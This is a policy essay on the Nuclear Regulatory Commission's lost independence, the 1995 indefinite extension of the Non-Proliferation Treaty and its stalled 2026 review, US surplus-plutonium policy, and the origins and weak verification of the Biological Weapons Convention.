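### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs, promoting nuclear power and regulating it, came into conflict early. In 1956 its expert advisers doubted the safety of a reactor planned near Detroit, Fermi 1. The commission approved construction anyway and kept the advisers' letter from the public. Congress responded in 1957 by giving the advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a permanent place in the statute and by making their reports on license applications public. It also required a public hearing on reactor applications. (Fermi 1 had a partial meltdown in 1966, but it injured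 no one.)

These reforms left both jobs with the same five commissioners. In 1972 and 1973, long hearings on emergency cooling systems revealed that some of the commission's experts doubted the systems would work, and that managers had discouraged them from speaking up. The oil embargo of October 1973 gave President Richard Nixon another reason to reorganize, since he wanted an agency that could concentrate on developing new sources of energy. A split suited critics of nuclear power as well as many supporters, who hoped the public would accept more reactors if it trusted the regulator.

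The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 made the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responsible for nuclear licensing and safety. The NRC's five members serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The act gave the job of promoting nuclear power to another agency, which Congress merged into the new Energy Department in 1977.

President Jimmy Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, in which a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down, found the NRC poorly managed. It recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss, because its members thought divided leadership made it hard for anyone to take charge or take the blame. Carter kept the five commissioners but strengthened the powers of the chair. People concerned with nuclear safety had therefore already made the Supreme Court's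 argument in *Slaughter*, that the public needs to know whom to blame, although they were trying to make the regulator tougher.

### The White House takes hold

In February 2025, President Trump ordered independent agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to send their significant regulations to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews ordinary departments' rules. Camacho (2026) reports in *How the NRC lost its independence* that the NRC can now publish a draft rule only after the office agrees to it, and that the president settles disagreements. The White House has applied this review even to routine measures, such as the annual rule that sets license fees. One person familiar with the discussions told Camacho that the aim was "no daylight" between the White House and the commission.

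On May 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14300, on reforming the NRC. It directed the agency to revise its regulations wholesale, with deadlines of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and a year for decisions on keeping existing ones running. It also directed the agency to reconsider its basic approach to radiation. American regulators have long assumed that every dose adds some risk of cancer, however small, and have required plants to keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable. Many in the industry think this makes them spend a great deal to prevent very little harm. The Energy Department dropped the requirement from its own rules in January 2026, and the NRC is reconsidering it in a rulemaking.

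Hanson, the commissioner whom Trump fired in June 2025, was a Democrat who had spoken out against cuts to the federal workforce. The White House emailed him the notice on a Friday evening, and he read it on Monday morning. Annie Caputo, a Republican who had long wanted looser safety standards, resigned that summer, citing family reasons. Three anonymous sources with knowledge of a White House meeting before she left said the president's personnel director had made clear to her that the energy secretary was in charge. If they are right, even a commissioner who agreed with much of the president's program found the new arrangement hard to accept.

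The Energy Department exists partly to promote nuclear power, so its influence over the NRC brings back some of the conflict that Congress tried to end in 1974. A senior department lawyer sits on the steering committee that guides the NRC's overhaul. David Wright, then the NRC's chair, told senators in September 2025 that the lawyer had spoken of the agency having to "sort of rubber-stamp" reactor designs that the Energy and Defense departments had approved. Wright said he had objected. Another person familiar with the meeting said the lawyer had only proposed that the agencies review designs at the same time.

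An October 2026 NRC rule lets companies use an earlier authorization from either department as part of their evidence that a commercial reactor is safe. This could spare the NRC from repeating sound work. It could also weaken the agency's review if its staff are pressured to accept the earlier judgment. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which has happened.

### The case for speed

The administration argues that overregulation has stifled nuclear power for decades. A year after the order, the NRC (2026) said it had issued the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades and approved the restart of the Palisades plant in Michigan, the first closed American plant to get such permission. It also said it had renewed the licenses of 18 reactors for another 20 years each, completing one review in a record time of under 12 months, and had a new licensing framework for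 advanced reactors ready almost two years before Congress's deadline.

Congress also wanted the NRC to move faster. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed the Senate 88 to 2, it told the agency to work more efficiently and to consider the benefits of nuclear power as well as its dangers. This strongly supports the reformers' case, because it suggests that insulation had protected slow habits that hardly any elected politician wanted to defend. But Congress left the commissioners' protection from removal in place, so the vote doesn't show that it wanted the president to run the agency.

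The NRC's achievements are mostly gains in speed, and they provide little evidence of whether the faster reviews catch as many problems. Some of the projects also began before the order. Judi Greenwald, who heads the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that favors advanced reactors, told Camacho that the White House hadn't realized how much faster the NRC was already becoming. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, blames the lack of new plants mainly on cheap natural gas and scarce financing. If he is right, loosening the rules could increase risk without leading to many more reactors.

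White House control has sometimes slowed the NRC. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion machines in May 2025, but it went to the White House for review in July and was still there the following February. By then the agency had also lost more than 10 percent of its staff in a year.

Two people who chaired the NRC under President Barack Obama object to its loss of independence. Allison Macfarlane says that when the White House or another agency tells the NRC how to do its job, politicians and the industry are influencing the regulator at the expense of public safety. Stephen Burns says White House review has made rulemaking less transparent. Burns's complaint seems more serious. A president is entitled to argue for a looser standard in public, but if he negotiates it before the draft appears, voters can't tell whether the experts agreed with him. Burns did welcome guidance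 that lets NRC staff study a design while another department is still testing it, but he wants to see whether the agency will use its own judgment afterwards.

### How far *Slaughter* reaches

Most of this happened before the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. That case was about the Federal Trade Commission, and the Court expressly declined to rule on officials who were not part of it.

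Most of the lawyers who commented thought the ruling applied to the NRC's commissioners anyway. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) lists the NRC among the agencies whose members the president can now remove at will. Scott Segal of the law firm Bracewell (2026) said that the NRC exercises exactly the functions that the majority assigned to the president. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented, named nuclear energy first among the subjects that Congress and past presidents had chosen to keep at a distance from partisan politics.

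A few lawyers were more careful. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) cites Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School on the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees electricity and gas markets. Peskoe said the Court hadn't explicitly ended the commissioners' protection from being fired, and that to test it, a president would have to fire a commissioner and the commissioner would have to sue. The same is formally true of the NRC, but a commissioner who expects to lose such a case has little reason to act as if the protection still existed.

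The ruling may also affect officials below the commissioners, such as the legal and technical judges on the NRC's licensing boards, who hear challenges to license applications. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court left open whether the president can directly remove officials appointed by an agency's leaders, and that the decision may have implications for judges who work inside agencies. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, warned in his separate opinion, "The ability to judge disputes in-house remains, but now the house is white."

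*Loper Bright*, a separate 2024 decision, limits what a president can do with this control. Judges used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but now they must decide for themselves what the law means. The Regulatory Review argues that this should stop a president from simply reinterpreting the NRC's duty to protect the public. It also warns that judges lack the expertise to weigh technical risks and usually get involved only after someone challenges a license, by which time a company may already have started building.

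### Hearings and expert review

Since the people of a state can't set their own radiation limits, an NRC hearing is one of the few places where people living near a reactor can formally challenge it. On October 30, 2026, the NRC announced a final rule to speed up these hearings. They often used to take years, and the agency now aims to finish most of them in about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Judges will start hearing a dispute as soon as practicable after they admit it, instead of waiting for the NRC's staff to complete their technical review as they did before.

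An earlier start could reveal a design problem while it is still cheap to fix, but it could also force local groups with little money to argue their case before seeing the staff's full analysis. In proposing the rule, the NRC said it would also prevent late challenges from causing unnecessary delay and reduce the parties' duty to share evidence. Applicants must still meet the same safety standards, but outsiders trying to show that one falls short may have less time and information.

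Since the reforms of 1957, the law has also required some hearings that nobody has asked for. In *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), a rule that took effect in May, the NRC gave itself more freedom in how it conducts these hearings.

In November the agency turned to the expert committee that Congress had made permanent after the Fermi 1 affair. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), a new rule will focus the committee's reviews on significant safety issues, including those involving "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies. The committee's chair, Greg Halnon, supports the change, and sparing scarce experts from reviewing familiar designs makes some sense. But those designs can still have new problems, and a committee with a narrower remit will depend more on others to notice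 them.

The NRC issued the committee's new remit as a direct final rule, which skips the usual proposal and takes effect unless the agency receives significant objections. The remit can't take effect before late January 2027.

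## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and weapons-usable material

American regulators can license domestic reactors, but they can't stop another country from building a nuclear weapon. Governments have tried to prevent that by treaty.

The first attempt at international control of nuclear technology failed. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented a plan to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mines, and inspect the rest. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. To make punishment for cheating certain, Baruch also proposed that no permanent member of the UN Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator.

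The Soviet Union, which was secretly working on its own bomb, wanted the Americans to destroy theirs first and refused to give up the veto. It had some reason to be suspicious, because the United States would have kept its weapons during the transition and could count on winning most votes at the United Nations. The commission endorsed the plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it and so keep its veto.

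### A treaty with two classes of members

Four countries had nuclear weapons in 1963, when President John F. Kennedy warned that as many as 25 might have them in the 1970s. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, was meant to prevent this spread through a bargain. Countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. These five countries, the United States, Russia (originally the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China, promise not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons. Every other member promises never to acquire them. In return, the non-nuclear members get a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of good-faith negotiations on disarmament, with no deadline.

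The non-nuclear members also accept safeguards, the accounting and inspection by which the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The main concern is weapons-usable material, meaning plutonium and highly enriched uranium of a kind that would work in a bomb. Each country declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors compare the accounts with records at each site, take measurements, and leave seals and cameras behind to show whether anyone has moved material between visits. (The treaty against biological weapons has no inspectors at all, while some proposals for an international AI inspectorate take the Vienna agency as their model.)

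The treaty doesn't require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections, though all of them have voluntarily opened some civilian sites. Inspectors were also much better at checking what a country had declared than at finding what it had hidden. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq, a treaty member, had been running a secret weapons program. In 1997 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency approved a further agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but each country can choose whether to sign it. If the board finds a country in breach, it reports the case to the Security Council, where the five nuclear-weapon states still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

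Amending the treaty is close to impossible because a majority of all the parties must approve the change, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. An approved amendment binds only the countries that ratify it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is very hard to amend but much easier to leave. A country that wants to withdraw must give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council, and describe the "extraordinary events" that it believes have jeopardized its supreme interests. Whether its voters or parliament have any say depends on its own constitution. American presidents have left treaties without a vote in Congress, as George W. Bush did in 2002 with a treaty limiting missile defenses.

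### Twenty-five years and then a choice

The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to be permanent, but Italy, Switzerland, West Germany and others refused to commit permanently without firm guarantees that the countries with nuclear weapons would disarm. The negotiators compromised on an initial term of 25 years, after which a conference would decide, by a majority of the parties, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a further fixed period or periods.

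This clause let the non-nuclear states withhold their support for extending the treaty, but it also allowed a bare majority of governments to make the treaty permanent for every member. Parliaments had accepted the clause when they ratified the treaty, so governments did not need their approval again. Levinson and Sachs's second measure of entrenchment compares how hard a rule is to undo with how hard it was to make. By that measure, the treaty's permanence is unusually strongly entrenched, because it needed only a simple majority to adopt, while removing it by amendment would need the consent of all five nuclear-weapon states.

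The conference opened in New York on April 17, 1995, with 175 of the treaty's 178 parties present. Its president, the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, hoped to avoid a vote because he thought a visible split would weaken confidence in the treaty. By May 5 he had three proposals, according to Dhanapala and Rydell's *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (2005). Canada's, which more than a hundred countries had signed, would have made the treaty permanent without conditions. Mexico's would also have made it permanent but attached a list of goals, including a ban on nuclear tests. Indonesia and ten other members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries outside the Cold War alliances, proposed a series of 25-year periods, each following automatically unless a majority voted to stop.

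Dhanapala built his compromise on a South African idea. South Africa had dismantled its own small nuclear arsenal before joining the treaty in 1991, so other countries took its opinion seriously. Jean du Preez, then a foreign ministry official, describes how the country reached its position in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* (du Preez, 2026). At a meeting in Pretoria two weeks before the conference, the foreign minister and his adviser both wanted a limited extension. Deputy President Thabo Mbeki overruled them. He compared freedom from the threat of nuclear annihilation to a basic human right, and thought the treaty was too important to risk. He wanted it made permanent, together with a set of principles that du Preez and a colleague had to draft overnight. In this account, a handful of ministers and officials settled the country's position, only a year after its first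 fully democratic election.

The final package had three decisions and a resolution:

- The first decision strengthened the treaty's review conferences, the meetings every five years at which the parties examine how it is working. It provided for three preparatory sessions before each conference and told them to discuss substance as well as procedure.
- The second set out principles and objectives. They included a test ban by 1996, negotiations on a treaty to end the production of material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals.
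- The third extended the treaty indefinitely.
- The resolution called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Egypt and other Arab states had pressed for action because Israel, which almost everyone believes has nuclear weapons, had never joined the treaty.

Dhanapala considered the extension legally binding and the other two decisions "politically binding". Rauf and Johnson (1995), in *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension*, argued that all three bound the parties because the conference had adopted them under the treaty's extension clause. The nuclear-weapon states were determined that the permanent extension should not depend on the promises made with it. In 2018 a group of historians brought some of the diplomats together to compare their memories with the documents, and Onderco and Nuti published the discussions as *Extending the NPT?* (2020). The negotiators had split one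 line of the final text into three to avoid any hint of a condition.

The delegates never agreed on how to vote. The non-aligned countries wanted a secret ballot because they feared pressure, while the Western and Eastern groups wanted each country to announce its choice. Dhanapala got around the disagreement with careful wording. In an early draft, the conference made its decision "by consensus", but some governments rejected that wording. In the final text, the treaty continues indefinitely "as a majority exists" for that outcome. A government could accept that a majority existed without supporting permanence itself. On May 11, the conference adopted the whole package without a vote.

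The non-nuclear states had now given up their main bargaining power, the threat of refusing to renew the treaty when its term ended. Dhanapala hoped that tougher reviews would replace that threat. But a review conference can only criticize and recommend, and it works by consensus, so the countries under criticism can block the result. The opponents of permanence may also have settled for less than they could have obtained. The 2018 discussions revealed that the United States had been willing to consider a binding promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members, but it never had to make that offer.

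### Pressure and consent

Some scholars of international relations see the result as a victory for American power that entrenched an unequal system. They argue that after the Soviet Union collapsed, the spread of nuclear weapons was the main remaining threat to American military superiority, and smaller countries could no longer turn to a rival superpower for protection. The United States used this advantage. It proposed moving the conference from Geneva, the site of earlier reviews, to New York. The Energy Department paid for a delegate from Palau, a Pacific microstate, to attend. Shortly before the conference, Secretary of State Warren Christopher pointedly mentioned the American aid package that had saved Mexico's economy from collapse. American officials also insisted that the treaty would remain in force even if the conference failed to agree, so a country that held out might annoy Washington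 and gain nothing.

The diplomats' recollections support part of this criticism. According to Onderco and Nuti, the White House asked Mexico's leaders to silence the head of their delegation, Miguel Marín Bosch, and asked Venezuela's leaders to remove the head of theirs. Marín Bosch, who had been one of the strongest advocates of disarmament, complained afterwards that countries used to play in the stadium of the Cold War and were now playing in Yankee Stadium.

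Still, many of the people involved remember a real negotiation. Onderco thinks that the major powers made significant concessions to regional ones, and that the important new ideas didn't come from Washington or Moscow. Du Preez knows of no evidence that American pressure changed Mbeki's mind, although President Bill Clinton and General Colin Powell had both written to President Nelson Mandela about the treaty. Rauf and Johnson believe that most countries decided for themselves that their security required a lasting treaty, and that constant lobbying irritated governments that already agreed. But they also say the conference proved that power politics prevails when vital security interests are involved.

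These witnesses have reasons to remember the conference favorably. Dhanapala presided over it, du Preez was in the South African delegation, and Rauf was in the Canadian one. The critics, however, give too little weight to a small country's interest in keeping its neighbors from building bombs. Palau had nothing to gain from more countries having nuclear weapons, regardless of who paid for its delegates' travel.

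Nobody can know how a secret ballot would have gone. By Rauf and Johnson's count, about 80 countries supported indefinite extension in their opening speeches, and it needed about 90 votes to pass. Du Preez cites a survey by two advocacy groups that found only 63 to 73 clearly in favor of unconditional extension. He says many delegates who signed Canada's list privately admitted that their governments hadn't told them what position to take. The majority on Canada's list was therefore probably less committed than it looked. The absence of a vote shows that no government thought permanence was worth a public fight, but it doesn't show that they all wanted it.

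Du Preez now asks whether making the treaty permanent was a mistake. He points out that under a 25-year rollover, the parties would have had to renew it at the 2022 review conference, where the war in Ukraine might have made agreement impossible. This is a good argument against requiring a new vote to keep a safeguard in force. It is much weaker against Indonesia's proposal, under which the treaty would have continued unless a majority stopped it. Members would have kept a way out of permanence, and a failure to agree at one conference would not have ended the treaty.

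### What became of the promises

Negotiators finished the test ban in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never entered into force. Negotiations on ending the production of material for weapons haven't started. The United States and Russia have dismantled most of the nuclear weapons they had in 1995, partly through agreements with each other, the last of which expired in February 2026. As Kimball notes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026), the two largest arsenals now have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972.

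Under the 1995 principles, exporters were also supposed to supply nuclear material to non-nuclear states only if those states accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities. India, which is outside the treaty and has nuclear weapons, didn't meet this condition. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) points out that many exporters ignored the condition after the United States began pushing for nuclear trade with India in 2005. Governments had changed how the system worked without amending the treaty.

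North Korea tested the treaty's withdrawal clause. It joined in 1985 but didn't admit inspectors under a safeguards agreement until 1992, and they found discrepancies in its plutonium accounts. In March 1993 it gave notice of withdrawal, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. The other parties have never formally agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test. The treaty's entrenchment gave no protection against a government that was willing to leave and had an ally with a Security Council veto.

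Many non-nuclear states meanwhile lost patience with consensus. In July 2017, 122 of them voted at a UN conference to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for countries that join. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The treaty took effect in 2021 and has more than 70 parties, but no country with nuclear weapons took part in the negotiations or has joined. A majority of the world's governments therefore adopted a stricter rule that they couldn't apply to the few countries it was mainly about.

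The Middle East resolution contributed to the failure of the 2015 conference, where the United States blocked agreement over a proposal for a meeting on the weapons-free zone. The United States had sponsored the resolution calling for that zone twenty years earlier. In 2022 Russia, which had invaded Ukraine that February, objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

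### Deadlock in 2026

The next conference met in New York from April 27 to May 22, 2026, two months after the United States and Israel had begun their second war against Iran in less than a year. Both countries had attacked Iranian nuclear sites that were under safeguards. Many delegations wanted the conference to express concern about Iran because the International Atomic Energy Agency's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations.

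*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and never put the document forward, so no country formally blocked it.

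Both sides had reasonable arguments. Iran, like other non-nuclear members, had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the American delegate accused it of enriching uranium to levels with no civilian purpose while denying inspectors access. But the sentence singled out one country, and "never" went further than the treaty, which lets its members leave. Iran could also fairly ask what a country gains by opening its sites to inspectors if two nuclear-armed countries may bomb them anyway.

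The conference might well have failed even without this dispute. Viet had already dropped paragraphs on North Korea's weapons and the Zaporizhzhia plant, apparently because Russia objected, and their removal upset South Korea, Japan and several European governments. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure first to the Iran conflict, but also to the five nuclear-weapon states' resistance to serious disarmament talks.

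The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about almost everything else, but they worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. The final draft no longer asked them to start negotiating, and instead called for "constructive dialogue" that could help later talks. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists many other passages that negotiators removed or weakened, including the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely doesn't entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Many non-nuclear states had accepted the indefinite extension in 1995 on that understanding. The non-nuclear states kept a passage supporting the test ban, over American objections.

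On the last day, the United States proposed adopting only the section on improving future reviews. Russia and China opposed this, and it failed too. The American delegate questioned whether the review conferences were still relevant. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, replied in effect that the treaty's legal obligations remained. They remain because they were entrenched, which is the advantage of entrenchment. But after three failures in a row, the members have no working way to correct the treaty or hold one another to it, and their next conference isn't until 2031.

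### Few new nuclear powers

The treaty has done much better at its main purpose, preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The United Nations counts 191 parties, a figure that still includes North Korea. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. South Africa gave up its own bombs, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet ones on their territory. North Korea is the only country to have joined as a non-nuclear state and later built nuclear weapons.

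It is hard to know how much of this the treaty caused. Many governments never wanted nuclear weapons, others relied on American protection, and a few gave in to sanctions or threats. The treaty probably still helped, because a government can give up the bomb more easily when inspectors are checking that its neighbors have done so too.

The case for making the treaty permanent is weaker than the case for the treaty itself. By 1995 the treaty had already attracted 178 parties, including long-time critics such as France and China, while its future was still undecided. Permanence may have reassured governments that would otherwise have kept the option of building nuclear weapons in case the treaty lapsed. But it also removed a date on which the nuclear-weapon states would have had to justify their conduct, and they have since felt free to neglect their promises. If enough non-nuclear states conclude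 that only their half of the bargain is permanent, they could still withdraw under the exit clause.

### Plutonium and presidential policy

The treaty largely lets nuclear-weapon states decide what to do with their surplus plutonium. The United States has accumulated more than 50 metric tons of it from dismantled weapons, and much of its caution about civilian use has depended on presidential policy. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from spent reactor fuel, partly hoping that other countries would do the same. Ronald Reagan lifted the restriction four years later, but companies stayed out of reprocessing because of its cost.

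The government later planned to turn some of its weapons plutonium into reactor fuel at a plant in South Carolina. It abandoned the project in 2018 after huge cost overruns and chose instead to dilute the material and bury it in New Mexico. In May 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Energy Department to stop most of this work and find a use for the plutonium. That October, the department announced plans to offer industry 19.7 metric tons, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *US Department of Energy in negotiations with five companies over surplus plutonium* (2026). It began negotiations with five companies in May 2026.

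The U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Seeks to Transform Surplus Plutonium into Nuclear Fuel* (2026) presents the program as a way to turn a multibillion-dollar burden on taxpayers into an energy supply. Companies would pay for the processing facilities, and the department promises binding safeguards and "strict independent oversight". But the department would also authorize the facilities, so it would judge the safety of a program it wants to succeed. Energy Secretary Chris Wright once sat on the board of Oklo, one of the companies, though he sold his shares before taking office.

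*U.S. Selects Companies for Controversial Plutonium Transfer* (Clarke, 2026) reports that three Democrats in Congress objected to the plan in a letter to the department. They thought it made little economic sense, might help terrorists obtain plutonium, and would make it harder to persuade other countries not to separate their own. Former energy secretary Ernest Moniz added that weakening the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at the same time could lead companies to rush out reactors with security flaws. These are warnings, and nobody has reported a theft or accident under the program. But the critics' argument about other countries is strong, since Washington would be encouraging at home what it has discouraged abroad.

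Trump could halt the old program with an order, but he had to make an exception for the Energy Department's legal obligations to South Carolina. The state had sued over plutonium left there, and in a 2020 settlement the department paid it $600 million and agreed to remove 9.5 metric tons by 2037. Since 1983, Congress has barred the government from making weapons out of plutonium from civilian power reactors. It never banned the transfer of weapons plutonium to civilian use, so opponents of such transfers have had to look for other laws.

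In September 2026 two watchdog groups and a resident near the storage site sent the department a legal demand, according to nuclear-news' *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway* (2026). They want a public review under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions. The act can't stop the transfer outright, but it could force the department to explain the risks before it hands over the plutonium.

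## The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons for all its members, so it treats them more equally than the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. It grew out of President Richard Nixon's decision in 1969 to give up the American biological arsenal. The public argument that led to his decision started with an accident involving a chemical weapon.

### From dead sheep to a White House review

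In March 1968 the U.S. Army sprayed a nerve agent from an aircraft at Dugway Proving Ground in the Utah desert. Some of it drifted, and thousands of sheep died in nearby valleys. The Army was reluctant to admit the test, then argued that something else had killed the sheep. It eventually paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for them without accepting responsibility.

In February 1969, NBC broadcast a documentary about the accident and the Army's dumping of old weapons in the ocean. Richard McCarthy, a congressman from New York, watched it with his wife. When she asked what he knew about the subject, he had to answer "Nothing". He soon became one of the program's main critics in Congress. In April, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee questioned Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the government on these weapons. He told the senators that germs were too unpredictable to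 be useful to a country with nuclear weapons. On the day Meselson testified, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird wrote to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, to ask for a review of the chemical and biological programs.

That summer the press revealed an accident with a chemical weapon on Okinawa. The Japanese government hadn't known that the United States kept chemical weapons there. Congress then demanded regular reports on the programs and restricted how the military could store and dispose of the weapons. Laird supported these limits.

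Legislators and much of the public therefore wanted tighter control, but they knew very little about the biological program. In 1950 a Navy ship had released a cloud of supposedly harmless bacteria over San Francisco to see how many people a germ attack would reach. The Army went on to conduct many more open-air tests, and the public didn't learn until 1977 that there had been 239.

### Why Nixon gave up germs and kept nerve gas

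The White House review's main report, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policies on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), told officials to keep the distinction between chemical and biological weapons clearly in mind in policy, law, military planning and public discussion. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep both. The president's scientific advisers, including Meselson, replied that biological weapons were hard to store, slow to take effect and difficult to control.

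At the decisive meeting on November 18, 1969, only General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued for keeping the biological program. Nixon told the meeting that "the public relations aspect is very important". A week later he announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defense. The country kept its chemical weapons but promised not to use lethal ones first.

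Time's *Defense*, a news report from the following week, described a president rebuffing his generals. That was only partly right, since the secretary of defense had asked for the review and agreed with its outcome.

Historians still disagree about what moved Nixon. In a detailed 2002 history of the decision, the weapons expert Jonathan Tucker emphasized the television reports and pressure from Congress, though he also credited the scientists. Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel had stressed the scientists' role in their 1974 book, *Advice and Dissent*. Tucker suggested further motives in *Biological warfare*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Nixon was under heavy criticism for using herbicides in Vietnam, and defense planners may have feared that poorer countries would acquire biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb".

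Meselson had used a version of this last argument inside the government since 1963. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he recalls visiting the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, where a colonel told him that anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson saw the low cost as a reason to get rid of anthrax weapons. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries couldn't, so it had more to lose than anyone from a cheap substitute.

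In *Preventing “a virological Hiroshima”*, Balmer, Spelling and McLeish (2016) studied articles in the *New York Times*, the London *Times* and the *Guardian* from around the years when diplomats negotiated the treaty. Most of the coverage treated biological weapons as morally offensive but highly effective. A second line of reporting, often mixed in with the first, called them unpredictable and of doubtful military value. The articles don't show how much either view influenced Nixon, but they do show that people could oppose the weapons for nearly opposite reasons.

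Public pressure probably explains why the question reached the president in 1969, since scientists had petitioned Lyndon Johnson in 1966 and got nowhere. The judgment of Nixon's advisers about what the military could spare better explains why he gave up biological weapons but kept chemical ones, since most of the public's anger was about chemical weapons. Tucker doubted that this judgment was entirely candid. Secret field trials had shown that germs could kill on a huge scale, and he thought the renunciation was partly meant to persuade other countries that biological weapons weren't worth having.

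Nixon had not settled what to do about toxins, the poisons that living things make and chemists can sometimes copy. Kissinger gave him the choice of renouncing all toxins, only those that came from living organisms, or none. Nixon renounced them all in February 1970. Meselson had written a memo supporting that position, with a section on the president's credibility inspired by a newspaper editorial that asked how Nixon could accept botulism after giving up other weapons. Meselson says Kissinger later told him that this section was the only part of the memo that had mattered to Nixon. The account is secondhand and was given more than fifty years afterwards, but it fits with Nixon's remark about public relations.

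### What the treaty requires

A later president could have reversed Nixon's decision, so making it last required a treaty. Britain had proposed one in July 1969, and the Soviet Union, which had wanted to ban chemical weapons at the same time, agreed in 1971 to deal with biological weapons first. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on April 10, 1972, and took effect on March 26, 1975. The U.S. Senate approved it unanimously, with elected representatives openly accepting a limit on what their successors could do.

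Under the 1972 Convention, members undertake "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The Convention also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. The ban depends on purpose, not on a list of forbidden germs, and covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it applies to organisms that nobody had imagined in 1972. Members therefore do not need to amend the treaty each time biology advances. But purpose is very hard to inspect, because the same equipment may produce a vaccine or a weapon.

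Members must pass any national laws needed to enforce the ban on their own territory. The United States was slow to do this, and did not make it a federal crime for private people to develop or possess biological weapons until 1990. (Later American controls on dangerous pathogens go much further than the treaty requires.) Congress could repeal the 1990 law by an ordinary vote, but the treaty would still bind the country.

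*Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), explains how the treaty can change. The treaty has no end date, and members can withdraw with three months' notice, on much the same terms as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Any member may propose an amendment, which takes effect once a majority of members accept it, but only for the countries that accept it.

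The Biological Weapons Convention is less entrenched on paper than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it doesn't give any group of countries the veto over amendments that the five nuclear-weapon states have in that treaty. In practice, its members make almost all their decisions by consensus at review conferences, so a single government can block nearly anything. They have never amended the convention. The 1925 Geneva Protocol already prohibited the use of biological weapons, but in 1996 Iran proposed adding an explicit ban on use to the convention. The other members preferred to declare that the existing text covered it.

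The biggest gap in the convention is its lack of any formal means of verification. It asks members to consult one another about problems and lets them complain to the UN Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto. Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that the treaty has no independent inspection body. Its total budget in 2019 was $1.4 million.

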